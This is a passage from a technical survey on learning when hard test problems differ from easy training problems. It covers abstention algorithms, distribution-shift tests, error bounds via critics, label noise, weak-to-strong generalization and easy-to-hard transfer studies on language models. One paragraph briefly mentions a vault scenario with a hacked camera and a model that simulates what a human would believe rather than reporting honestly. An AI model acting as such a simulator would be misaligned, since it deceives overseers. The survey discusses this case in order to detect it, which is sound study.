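If two rules both fit the easy labels but give different answers to a hard problem, the labels do not determine its answer, and the learner can decline to answer it. To find such problems, the learner needs hard problems but not their labels. The modulus of transfer measures this disagreement over $Q$ as a whole, while a learner that abstains must detect it on each problem.

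### Abstaining where the rules disagree

Suppose the learner in the prime-number example considers just two rules, the supervisor's and the true one, which agree on every easy number and differ on 23 of the 380 hard ones. If the learner abstains on those 23, it gets the other 357 right whichever rule it uses, even though it cannot tell from its data which rule is correct.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee for every $Q$. The learner outputs a rule $h$ and a set $S$ of problems that it will answer. Two quantities count against it:

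$$\text{error} = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \neq f(x)], \qquad \text{rejection} = \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S].$$

The second quantity is needed because a learner could otherwise avoid all errors by never answering. It refers to easy problems because no general limit on abstention under $Q$ is possible, since the learner should sometimes abstain on every hard problem.

The threshold example shows both extremes. With a true threshold of 0.5, the rules that fit the easy labels agree on every hard problem, so the learner answers them all correctly. With a true threshold of 1.5, the rules disagree on every hard problem, so the learner answers none. If the threshold were still 1.5 but the hard problems were uniform on $[0.5, 1.5]$, the learner would answer the half below 1 and abstain on the rest.

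For richer classes of rules, a learner that abstains wherever rules that fit its training data disagree will abstain too often. Suppose each rule answers 1 on some interval and 0 elsewhere, and all the easy answers are 0. A rule whose interval lies in the gap between two neighbouring training problems fits all the labels, so the fitting rules disagree on nearly every new problem, including new easy ones. The learner can use the unlabelled hard problems to decide where to abstain. It can answer 0 in a gap that contains only a few of them, because this can cause only a few errors, but it should abstain in a gap that contains hundreds.

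The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, receives $n$ labelled easy problems and $n$ unlabelled hard ones. It first picks the rule $h$ with the fewest errors on the easy problems, then searches the class for the rule $c$ that maximises

$$\hat D_Q(h,c) - \Lambda\,\hat D_P(h,c), \qquad \Lambda = n+1,$$

where the hats mark shares of the two samples and the first term counts only hard problems that the learner still answers. With $\Lambda$ this large, a single disagreement on an easy problem costs more than disagreement on every hard problem can gain, so $c$ has to match $h$ on all the easy ones. If the maximum exceeds a chosen $\varepsilon$, the learner stops answering the problems on which $h$ and $c$ differ and searches again. Otherwise it is finished. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the hard sample, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

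The guarantee works because the class contains the true rule, which fits every easy label. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the hard sample among the problems it still answers, the true rule would qualify as $c$ and the search would go on. For a class of VC dimension $v$, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is at most $2\varepsilon$ and the rejection at most $\varepsilon$, for

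$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8v\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For thresholds ($v = 1$) with $\delta = 0.05$, 10,000 problems of each kind limit the error to 19% and the rejection rate to 9%. A million of each lower these limits to 2.2% and 1.1%. In ordinary learning without noise, the error shrinks faster, like $v/n$ instead of $\sqrt{v/n}$, but the paper proves that the slower rate is unavoidable here for some classes.

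The bound on how often the learner declines hard problems depends on how much $P$ and $Q$ overlap. If the learner declines 1.1% of problems from $P$, then the declined problems that are at most five times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$ make up at most 5.5% of $Q$. Across all hard problems, the share declined is at most the share declined under $P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. When the supports are disjoint, that distance is 1 and the bound is trivial.

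### Certifying a whole set of hard problems

Rejectron relies on a routine that finds the best-fitting rule in the class, and this search is NP-hard even for very simple classes, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask for a coarser decision that a computer can reach faster. The learner either accepts the hard distribution as a whole and outputs a rule, or rejects it. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

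- if it accepts, the rule's hard error is at most $\varepsilon$;
- if $Q = P$, it accepts.

One test compares moments, which are averages of products of up to $k$ features. The learner declines to answer if any moment differs noticeably between easy and hard problems. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the easy labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its answer. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, two polynomials that are close on easy problems are also close on hard ones. The true rule need not be a polynomial, but low-degree polynomials must bound it tightly from above and below.

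In another test, the learner uses the easy labels to rule out as many candidate rules as it can, then counts the hard problems on which the remaining candidates give different answers.

In the threshold example, easy problems average 0.5 and hard ones 1.5, so the moment test rejects regardless of the true threshold. The disagreement test accepts when the answers to the easy problems switch between 0.48 and 0.53, because no hard problem lies in that gap, and rejects when those answers are all 0. The second condition allows either result because it requires acceptance only when there is no shift.

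Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that moment tests can reject a whole test set after a tiny shift. They built versions that still accept when the total variation distance is on the order of $\varepsilon$, but most difficulty shifts are far larger. They also gave the first algorithms that abstain on single problems and run in time polynomial in the number of features $d$ for a fixed error. The table compares running times for both kinds of learner. A halfspace is a rule that answers yes on one side of a plane, and $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors.

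| Rules | Easy problems | Test of the whole set | Abstention on single problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, perfect labels | bell curve | $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ | $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| Halfspaces, imperfect labels | bell curve or random bits | $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ | $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^4)}$ |
| Intersections of $\ell$ halfspaces, imperfect labels | bell curve or random bits | $d^{\tilde O(\ell^6/\varepsilon^2)}$ | $d^{\tilde O(\ell^6/\varepsilon^4)}$ |
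| Decision trees of size $s$, imperfect labels | random bits | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |

These algorithms assume nothing about $Q$, but they need $P$ to have a simple known form, which a collection of school science questions does not have. Some classes also cannot be tested efficiently. For monotone functions of $d$ random bits, ordinary learning takes about $2^{\sqrt d}$ time, while Klivans and colleagues prove that any such test needs time exponential in $d$.

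*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient tests for broad classes of problems with numerical answers. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) speeds up abstention for rules that join $s$ conditions with "or", each of which joins several bits with "and". When the error and rejection rates are constant, the exponent of $d$ in the running time falls from about $\sqrt s$ to about $\log^2 s$.

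*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for arbitrary $P$, testing the whole set is as hard as abstaining on single problems. Whenever a test rejects, the learner can use the verdict to distinguish hard problems from easy ones slightly better than chance. By combining many such verdicts, it divides the problems into regions where the test accepts, regions that contain almost only easy problems and regions that contain almost only hard ones, and it abstains on the last kind. Even halfspaces therefore probably have no efficient test for arbitrary $P$. A learner avoids this obstacle if, during training, it can request the correct labels of problems it chooses.

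### Imperfect labels

If no rule in the class fits all the labels, the guarantees weaken quickly. Let $h^*$ be the rule with the smallest joint error. Chandrasekaran and colleagues limit the error on the hard problems that the learner answers to

$$R_Q(h^*) + \frac{R_P(h^*) + \min_{c \in \mathcal{H}} R_P(c)}{\eta} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\eta$ is the share of easy problems it may decline. Suppose the best rule disagrees with 1% of the easy labels and is perfect on hard problems. If the learner may decline 10% of easy problems, the second term is $0.02/0.1$, or 20 percentage points.

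Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposes a quantity that learners can compute without hard labels:

$$M(h) = \sup_{c \in \mathcal{H}} \big[\, D_Q(h,c) - R_P(c) \,\big], \qquad R_Q(h) \le M(h) + \lambda.$$

The inequality follows from taking $c = h^*$, because the hard error of $h$ is at most $D_Q(h,h^*) + R_Q(h^*)$. It is sharper than earlier guarantees, which also added the easy error of the best rule, but it still includes the unobservable joint error $\lambda$. The bound can also be pessimistic. With a true threshold of 0.5, even the true rule has $M = 0.5$, because the rule with threshold 2 errs on half of the easy problems and disagrees with the true rule on all the hard ones.

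### Estimating the error with a critic

Developers who already have a trained network may want an estimate of its hard error more than a rule for abstaining. The two error rates are related by

$$R_Q(h) = R_P(h) + \big[\,D_Q(h,f) - D_P(h,f)\,\big],$$

which is an identity, because $D_P(h,f)$ is $R_P(h)$. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace the unknown $f$ by a critic, a second rule trained to agree with $h$ on easy problems and to disagree with it as much as possible on hard ones. The critic maximises the bracket, which is Rejectron's objective with $\Lambda = 1$. The bound also adds a sampling term, about 3.4 percentage points for 10,000 problems of each kind and a 1% chance of failure.

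The bound holds if the bracket is at least as large for the critic as for the true rule. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. They defend it by arguing that the critic is trained to make $h$ fail, while nobody chose the true rule for that purpose. Their critics are linear rules that use either the network's internal features or its logits, the scores it gives to each answer. Restricting the critic to linear rules gives a less pessimistic bound than allowing it to be any network, but the critic can then miss errors that depend on information the features have lost.

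In experiments on image benchmarks, the bound almost always held, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. The few violations came from networks trained to produce similar features for both domains. This is plausible because a critic that uses these aligned features has little information left to help it disagree on hard images while agreeing on easy ones.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, found a source of needless pessimism where easy and hard problems overlap. The critic has to agree and disagree with the network on similar inputs there, and it ends up disagreeing too much. To correct this, they train a detector to estimate the probability that a problem is hard, and multiply each hard problem's contribution to the disagreement by that probability. They assume that in the region of overlap the network errs no more often on hard problems than on easy ones.

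The table gives their results for critics that take the logits as input and for an older method that predicts accuracy from the share of test problems on which the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. An estimate is valid if it does not exceed the true accuracy.

| Method | Average gap to true accuracy | Valid estimates | Average gap, aligned features | Valid estimates, aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
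| Confidence threshold | 6.6 points | 29% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| Critic | 15.3 points | 99% | 8.8 points | 75% |
| Critic with overlap correction | 11.9 points | 93% | 7.4 points | 73% |

The correction makes the estimates closer but less reliable. Mishra and Liu saw little improvement when the true accuracy was low, probably because there was little overlap to correct for. Difficulty shifts are likely to be similar cases.

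### Recognising unfamiliar problems

A simpler alarm would ignore the answers and check only whether a problem resembles the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study a detector that receives examples from $P$ alone and must then decide whether each new problem came from $P$ or $Q$. They prove that disjoint supports do not guarantee that this can be learned, even if the number of examples needed may depend on the distributions. After any finite sample, many choices of $P$ and $Q$ remain possible, and a new problem that belongs to $P$ under one choice can belong to $Q$ under another.

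Assumptions about geometry make detection possible. If every unfamiliar problem is at least some known distance from every familiar one, the detector can accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example. If the support of $P$ is convex and $P$ has a density, the detector can accept whatever lies between training examples. In the threshold example, a detector trained on 10,000 easy problems would on average accept everything from about 0.0001 to 0.9999. It would flag every hard problem, even in the world where the learner answers all of them correctly.

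### Silent alarms and constant alarms

A learner gets no warning when the difficulty does not show in the input. In the diamond vault, a hacked camera can produce a video that looks like those from training, and then neither a detector nor a comparison of moments can detect the problem. The same happens in the marble problems if the learner reads only the comparing word, because the test must then accept a rule that gets every turned problem wrong.

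The disagreement check can also fail because the learner's class of rules is too small. If the class contains the supervisor's rule for prime numbers but not the true one, there may be no disagreement about 121 or 143, and the learner then answers both wrongly without abstaining. Similarly, in the vault example, disagreement can expose the human simulator only if the class contains a rule that behaves like the honest reporter and the search finds it.

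A larger class fixes this but reduces coverage. If the rules in the threshold example may switch twice, the learner abstains on every hard problem, even when the true threshold is 0.5 and it would have answered them all correctly. Neural networks are so flexible that those fitting the training data can likewise disagree on every hard problem. Rosenfeld and Garg avoid this by restricting the critic, so their estimates depend on the restriction being right.

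When a learner constantly abstains, developers at least learn that their training data do not determine the answers to the hard problems. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstention can do harm when it falls mostly on one group, as with a face classifier trained mainly on light-skinned people. In that case they recommend collecting more varied training data instead, which is seldom possible for hard problems.

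## Is it better to train on correct easy labels or on flawed hard ones?

Developers who need a model for hard problems can train it on easy problems that a supervisor labels correctly, or on hard problems that the supervisor sometimes labels incorrectly. Training on easy labels leaves an extrapolation error, because rules that fit those labels can still differ on hard problems. Training on hard labels avoids the need to extrapolate, but the model may learn the supervisor's mistakes. How many it learns depends on both the number of mistakes and their pattern.

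### Random flips and systematic mistakes

Suppose the supervisor answers 20% of hard yes-or-no problems wrongly, and chance decides which ones. Write $\eta$ for this flip rate. A rule $h$ disagrees with a label if exactly one of the two is wrong, so

$$\Pr[h(x) \neq \text{label}] = R_Q(h)(1-\eta) + (1-R_Q(h))\,\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,R_Q(h).$$

If 20% of the hard labels are flipped at random ($\eta = 0.2$), a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of them, and a rule that is wrong on 10% of hard examples disagrees with 26%. The perfect rule still has the fewest disagreements, but the gap between the two is 6 points, down from 10 with correct labels. Detecting a gap 0.6 times as large takes $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8, times as much data. For a finite class of rules, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) derives a sample size with this factor, $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, following an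 older proof by Angluin and Laird. The factor is 25 when 40% of the labels are flipped.

The damage from random label flips vanishes with unlimited data. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) shows this for a simple classifier that adds up a problem's similarities to the examples labelled "yes" and subtracts its similarities to those labelled "no". Flipping labels at a rate $\eta$ multiplies the total by $1-2\eta$, which doesn't change its sign if $\eta$ is below one half. Even if the flip rate varies between problems, a learner that can represent the true rule will find it with enough data, as long as the supervisor is more likely to be right than wrong on each problem.

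Now suppose the supervisor always gets the same 20% of hard problems wrong. In the threshold example, if the true threshold is 1.5 and the supervisor believes it is 1.7, all the labels between 1.5 and 1.7 are wrong. A learner that fits these labels puts its threshold at 1.7 and also gets 20% of hard problems wrong. Adding a million more labels doesn't reduce this error, because the learner only estimates the supervisor's threshold more precisely.

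Asking the supervisor the same question again exposes random errors. If each answer is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong 6% of the time. Systematic errors remain however many times the question is repeated.

### When the easy labels win

With enough data, the systematic part of the label error is what matters. Correct easy labels are better if extrapolating from them produces less error on the hard problems than the systematic mistakes in the hard labels do. When the true threshold is 0.5, training on easy labels already gives a perfect score on the hard problems, so any systematic mistake in the hard labels makes them the worse choice. When every easy answer is 0, the learner's best guess has an average error of 25% on the hard problems, so hard labels with a 20% systematic error are slightly more useful.

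With less data, random errors matter too. At a transfer exponent of 2, 10,000 easy labels are about as useful as 100 correct hard labels, or 280 hard labels with 20% flipped at random.

The error from extrapolating from easy problems to hard ones is easier to estimate than the error from training on flawed hard labels. Disagreement among the rules that fit the easy labels indicates how large the extrapolation error may be, but finding the supervisor's systematic errors requires correct hard labels.

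### Why a student need not copy its supervisor

So far the learner has fitted the supervisor's mistakes, but it does not always do so. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the experiment that made this well known. Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and the student recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two. Training a more capable model on a less capable one's labels is called weak-to-strong training. The 2026 paper sorts earlier explanations into three groups, which attribute the student's gains to its greater capacity, different regularisation (a penalty on complicated rules), or stopping training early.

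One reason a student may not copy a mistake is that no rule in its class can express it. Suppose hard problems are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is 0 below 1.5 and 1 above it. If the supervisor wrongly answers 0 on everything above 1.8, a student limited to threshold rules can't switch back to 0 there, so a threshold of 1.5 still fits the labels best. The student then gets every hard problem right, even though the supervisor gets 20% of them wrong. But if the supervisor answers 0 on everything above 1.7, a threshold of 2 fits the labels better than 1.5 does, and the student gets 50% of the hard problems wrong, compared with the supervisor's 30%.

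This bad case cannot occur with linear rules and squared error. If the student's class contains the true rule, the student's error equals the supervisor's error minus the part that the class cannot express. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) credits this identity to Charikar and colleagues (2024). Geometrically, the supervisor's error is the long side of a right-angled triangle, and the student's error is the short side that lies within the student's class.

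Training can also keep a student from copying a mistake that its model class could express. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies networks with random fixed features and finds that the student imitates the components of the supervisor's rule up to a certain polynomial degree, while its higher-degree components barely move from their starting values. Such a student would copy the supervisor's simple errors but avoid the complicated ones.

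### Problems that carry both an easy and a hard clue

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) attribute this kind of generalization to the data. Suppose a supervisor can diagnose patients from a sign on the skin but cannot read a subtler pattern in the blood. Of 1,000 patients, 400 have only an informative skin sign, 300 have only an informative blood pattern, and 300 have both. The supervisor correctly diagnoses the 700 patients with an informative skin sign and guesses for the other 300, so it misdiagnoses about 150.

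A student that sees both clues trains on these labels. Among the 600 patients with an informative blood pattern, the label agrees with the blood in about 450 cases: all 300 patients with both clues and half of the other 300. The student can therefore learn to read the blood and then diagnose the patients for whom the supervisor was guessing. Without the patients who have both clues, the labels would agree with the blood only half the time, and the pattern would appear uninformative.

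The bridge depends on the supervisor's errors being uninformative. If the supervisor mislabeled all 300 patients with only the blood pattern, the labels would agree with the blood in 300 cases and contradict it in 300. With more such patients, a student that weighed this evidence would learn the opposite of what the blood pattern means.

Shin and colleagues turn the idea into a bound. Let $\varepsilon_2$ be the supervisor's error rate on problems with only the hard clue. Let $a$ be the share of correctly labelled mixed problems on which the student departs from the label, and $b$ the share on which its answer is unstable under small changes to the problem. If the mislabelled problems have enough neighbours among the correctly labelled mixed ones, as measured by a number $c$, then the student's error on problems with only the hard clue is at most

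$$D(h,g) + \varepsilon_2 - 2c\,\varepsilon_2\,(1-a-b),$$

where $D(h,g)$ is the student's disagreement with the supervisor on those problems. (The full theorem treats each answer class separately.) With $\varepsilon_2 = 0.5$, $c = 0.9$ and $a = b = 0$, the bound is $D(h,g) - 0.4$. A student that copied every label there would have a negative error, so no such student can meet the conditions. A rule that is stable and right on the mixed problems has to break with the supervisor on their neighbours.

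The share of mixed problems is called the overlap density, which is different from overlap between $P$ and $Q$. Overlap between $P$ and $Q$ concerns which problems can occur in training. It holds automatically when the supervisor labels problems drawn from $Q$, but the student still can't recover without mixed problems. Mixed problems can also exist without overlap between $P$ and $Q$. Suppose $P$ consists of the 700 patients with a skin sign, all labelled correctly, and $Q$ of the 300 without one. The supports are disjoint, but the student could learn the blood pattern from the mixed patients in $P$. It may not, because the skin sign alone explains every easy label.

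Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 language datasets, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise one of 8 billion parameters, both small by current standards. The student generally improved as the share of mixed problems rose, though it could do worse than its supervisor when there were too few. The researchers had to infer which problems were mixed, partly from the supervisor's confidence. Raising the mixed share also removed problems with unreliable labels, which could account for some of the improvement. They avoided this confound in a simulation by adding mixed problems to a fixed set of others, and the gains there were mainly on problems with only the hard clue.

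### What gradient descent does with the bridge

In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) follow a student's training step by step. Each problem in their model has three patches in random order, two with signals that indicate the answer and one with noise. An easy signal always points the same way for a given answer, while a hard signal can appear with either sign, so both $\nu$ and $-\nu$ can mean "yes". The supervisor is a linear network, so its response to $-\nu$ is the opposite of its response to $\nu$, and it is right exactly half the time on problems with only hard signals. The student is a two-layer ReLU network, which can assign different units to the two signs.

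If a share $p_h$ of the problems has only hard signals, the supervisor's error is close to $p_h/2$ after ordinary training. The student's performance depends on the number $n$ of problems that the supervisor labels for it.

- With few problems, the student mostly memorises the noise in each one. Its final error depends on the ratio $n\,p_b^2\lVert\nu\rVert^4/(\sigma^4 d)$, where $p_b$ is the share of mixed problems, $\sigma$ the noise level and $d$ the number of dimensions per patch. Above one constant the error is close to zero, even though the student has fitted every wrong label. Below another constant, it is at least $0.12\,p_h$.
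- With many problems, the student learns both signals before it memorises any noise. At that stage it gives the correct answer even to the training problems whose labels are wrong.

A simulation with $p_h = p_b = 0.3$ matched these predictions. The supervisor's accuracy was 85.1%, close to the predicted $1 - p_h/2 = 85\%$. With 75 problems (a ratio of about 0.5), the student ended up no better than its supervisor. With 2,000 problems (a ratio of about 13.5), the student surpassed its supervisor. With 20,000 problems, the student was nearly perfect early on and then got worse as training continued.

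Oh and colleagues offer an explanation for this late decline, though they do not prove that it happens. Once the student has learned the signals, the correctly labelled problems produce almost no loss, so the mislabelled ones dominate the remaining updates and the student gradually unlearns the hard signal. The decline is hard to notice from the supervisor's labels, because the student's agreement with them keeps rising while its accuracy falls. Reliably choosing when to stop training therefore requires some correct hard labels.

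The theorems also require mixed problems to outnumber hard-only ones by some constant factor, although the simulation worked with equal shares. In a test on digit images, some dimmed to make them hard, the students of a supervisor with about 86% accuracy reached 84.6% with 500 training images, 88.5% with 1,500 and 86.6% with 2,500. This rise and fall fits the theory, but the differences are not much larger than the spread between runs.

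### How far a student can get from its supervisor

Any student that outperforms its supervisor has to disagree with it. For error rates, the triangle inequality gives

$$R_Q(g) - D_Q(h,g) \;\le\; R_Q(h) \;\le\; R_Q(g) + D_Q(h,g).$$

If the supervisor errs on 20% of hard problems and the student agrees with 95% of its labels, the student's error is between 15% and 25%. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version for models that output probabilities. With $K$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over problems and a positive constant $C$,

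$$K(f,g) - C\sqrt{K(g,h)} \;\le\; K(f,h) \;\le\; K(f,g) + C\sqrt{K(g,h)}.$$

$K(g,h)$ limits how much the student can improve on its supervisor. Training on the supervisor's labels minimises this quantity, so training too thoroughly prevents the student from outperforming the supervisor.

Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 2, the student's calibration error lies within $2\sqrt{1-e^{-K(g,h)}}$ of the supervisor's. If the divergence $K(g,h)$ is 0.01, the two errors differ by at most about 0.2. A student that closely imitates an overconfident supervisor will therefore be overconfident too.

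Somerstep and colleagues ask whether a better way to use the flawed labels would remove the error entirely. In their model, a hidden concept determines how a question should be answered. The student's earlier training and the new task contain the same questions, but the concepts occur with different frequencies. (Here, $P$ and $Q$ contain different problems.) Training on a mix of the old data and the supervisor's labels generally does not produce the right answers, even with unlimited data, because both sources are biased.

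A popular alternative is label refinement, in which the strong model reads some of the supervisor's labelled examples, writes its own answers to the questions, and then trains on those answers. The results depend on how reliably the model identifies the concept behind the examples. If it infers the right concept 90% of the time, about a tenth of the new labels follow the wrong one, however many questions it answers. Somerstep and colleagues prove that deconvolution, a procedure that works backwards from the mixture, does converge to the right answers, but they describe it as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

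### Supervisors outside their own training range

In most of this theory, the supervisor learned from the same kind of problem that it later labels. Under a difficulty shift it has learned from easy problems and labels hard ones, so it must extrapolate too. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested a case of this kind. They trained a small image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted versions for a stronger model. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered,

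$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}},$$

which is 1 if flawed labels are as good as correct ones and negative if the student does worse than its supervisor. It was positive on ordinary photographs but negative for 11 of the 19 types of corruption. Corruption isn't difficulty in the sense of more reasoning steps, but the experiment shows that a supervisor on unfamiliar ground can make a student worse than itself.

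The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and adjusts their weights while the student trains, starting with the problems on which all the supervisors agree. Compared with the best alternative, the paper reports improvements of 55% on images, 57% on text and 33% on learning human preferences. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor. The method relies on the supervisors making different mistakes. If they all follow the comparing word in turned marble problems, they agree on the wrong answers, and the student trains on those first.

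### Choosing supervisors and labels

The most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from. Suppose the problems have three uncorrelated features of variance 1, and the student can use only $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are enough to express the true rule $f$. One supervisor answers $f + 2x_1$ and another answers $f + x_1 + 3x_3$, so their squared errors are 4 and 10. The student learns all of the first supervisor's error but only the $x_1$ part of the second's, so its own squared error is 4 with the first supervisor and 1 with the second. Li and Cai prove that weighting supervisors by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse for the student than the best weighting.

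They also show that unlabelled problems are not enough to settle the choice. In their example, $u$, $z$ and $v$ are random signs, and the student sees only $u$ and $z$. One supervisor answers $2u+z+v$. If the truth is $\tfrac12u+v$, the supervisor's squared error is 3.25 and its student's is 4.25. If the truth is $-\tfrac12u-v$, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25. The questions and the supervisor's answers are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether the student will improve on the supervisor.

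A few correct labels can fill this gap. With five supervisors, 100 correct labels and answers whose average square is at most 1, the excess error from choosing the weights is at most 0.04, however many features the student uses. But these labels must come from the problems the student will be used on, so correct labels for easy problems would not work. The results assume a linear learner and squared error, and all the experiments are synthetic.

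Developers can also filter a single supervisor's labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer is right, and keep only the highest-scoring answers. For mathematics, the network learned from problems with known answers and then scored the supervisor's answers to a different, harder set of problems. On the final test of competition problems, the supervisor solved 4.3% and the student solved 10.9% before training. The student reached 19.6% after training on unfiltered labels, 22.0% on filtered labels and 22.9% on correct labels.

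This method combines the two options by training a filter on correct easy labels and using it to select which flawed hard labels to keep. In a test on chess puzzles, the filter also moved the training set back towards easy problems. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by students of each size. It includes a control that matches the filtered set's difficulty but not its label accuracy.

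| Student (billions of parameters) | Random selection | Same difficulty as filtered | Filtered | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| 8 | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| 14 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Easier puzzles alone explain most of the gain for the smallest student but none of it for the two largest. However, the chess filter was trained on correctly labelled puzzles of the same kind as those it scored, and nobody would have such labels for problems beyond the supervisor's ability. Filters became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained them on one task format, such as multiple-choice questions, and applied them to another, such as chess.

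## Do language models trained on easy problems do well on hard ones?

Researchers usually test this by comparing three versions of a language model on the same hard problems. One gets no training for the task, one trains on easy problems, and one trains on hard problems with correct answers. All three start from the same model, pretrained to predict a very large collection of text. The training for the task is short and can be fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights on a small set of examples, or in-context learning, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

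### Easy data closed most of the gap in 2024

Hase and colleagues summarised this comparison in one number, the supervision gap recovered. If $A_{\text{none}}$, $A_{\text{easy}}$ and $A_{\text{hard}}$ are the accuracies of the three versions on hard problems, it is

$$\frac{A_{\text{easy}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{hard}} - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

It equals 100% when easy training data are as good as hard data, and 0% when they are no better than no training.

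Their main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and they used four sets of questions: school science (ARC), high-school and college science (part of the MMLU benchmark), trivia questions that combine several facts, and grade-school math word problems (GSM8K). With eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, the model recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on all four sets and for every human measure of difficulty they tried. Results were similar for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on 160 examples also gave similar results, except on the math problems, where easy examples worked noticeably worse than hard ones.

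Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The recovered share was 96% ± 10 points for school science sorted by grade, 97% ± 59 points for college science, and 72% ± 93 points for trivia. The wide margins arise because the formula divides by a small gain in accuracy. On the high-school and college questions together, ten examples raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%, and an accuracy measured on 603 college questions has a standard error of about two points.

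Training examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, but those from third-grade science recovered only 57%.

Hase and colleagues also asked when it would be better to buy easy training data than hard. They mislabelled hard training questions twice as often as easy ones, and models trained on easy data did better once the error rates reached 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones. Such rates are realistic for specialised questions. When they assumed instead that hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, models trained on easy data did better more often than not. The first experiment varied only the number of wrong labels, and a supervisor who makes systematic errors on hard problems could make hard data even worse.

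### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in November 2025. They used the question difficulties they had estimated from thousands of models with the Rasch formula. For each of the ten difficulty bins, they fine-tuned a model on that bin and tested it on the other nine. They ran this experiment on six sets of questions with seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters, and compared each result with the same model before fine-tuning.

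The gains were mostly in bins close to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin improved on neighbouring bins, but the benefit faded quickly from the sixth bin upwards. When the training and test bins were far enough apart, accuracy often fell below that of the model before fine-tuning, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. On a collection of reasoning puzzles, for example, training on the hardest bins made models worse at the easy ones.

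On ARC, fine-tuning had almost no effect anywhere. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across many difficulty bins, but the Llama models mostly did not. Larger models were more accurate overall but did not transfer any better between difficulty levels.

The study also measured how well human and model difficulty agree, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The highest value was 0.56, for answer length on competition math problems. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on the competition problems, and most other correlations were weak. The hardest bin included a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, while the easiest included an eighth-grade question about the harm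 a dam can do to a river.

The difficulty ranking seems reliable. Estimates from a random quarter of the models ranked the questions in almost exactly the same order as estimates from all of them, and newer models not used in the estimates were also less accurate on the harder bins. A wrong answer key can make a question look hard, but the researchers found only five wrong keys in GSM8K's hardest bin, less than 4% of its questions.

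However, *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found much better agreement between people and models about which questions are harder. The researchers asked human judges which of two questions was harder. Model-based difficulty matched the majority's choice on 94% of pairs from GSM8K, 74% from ARC and 73% from a test of common sense, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Kordi and colleagues, Ding's team had selected the models whose rankings best matched human judgements, which would raise the agreement.

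### Why the two studies disagree

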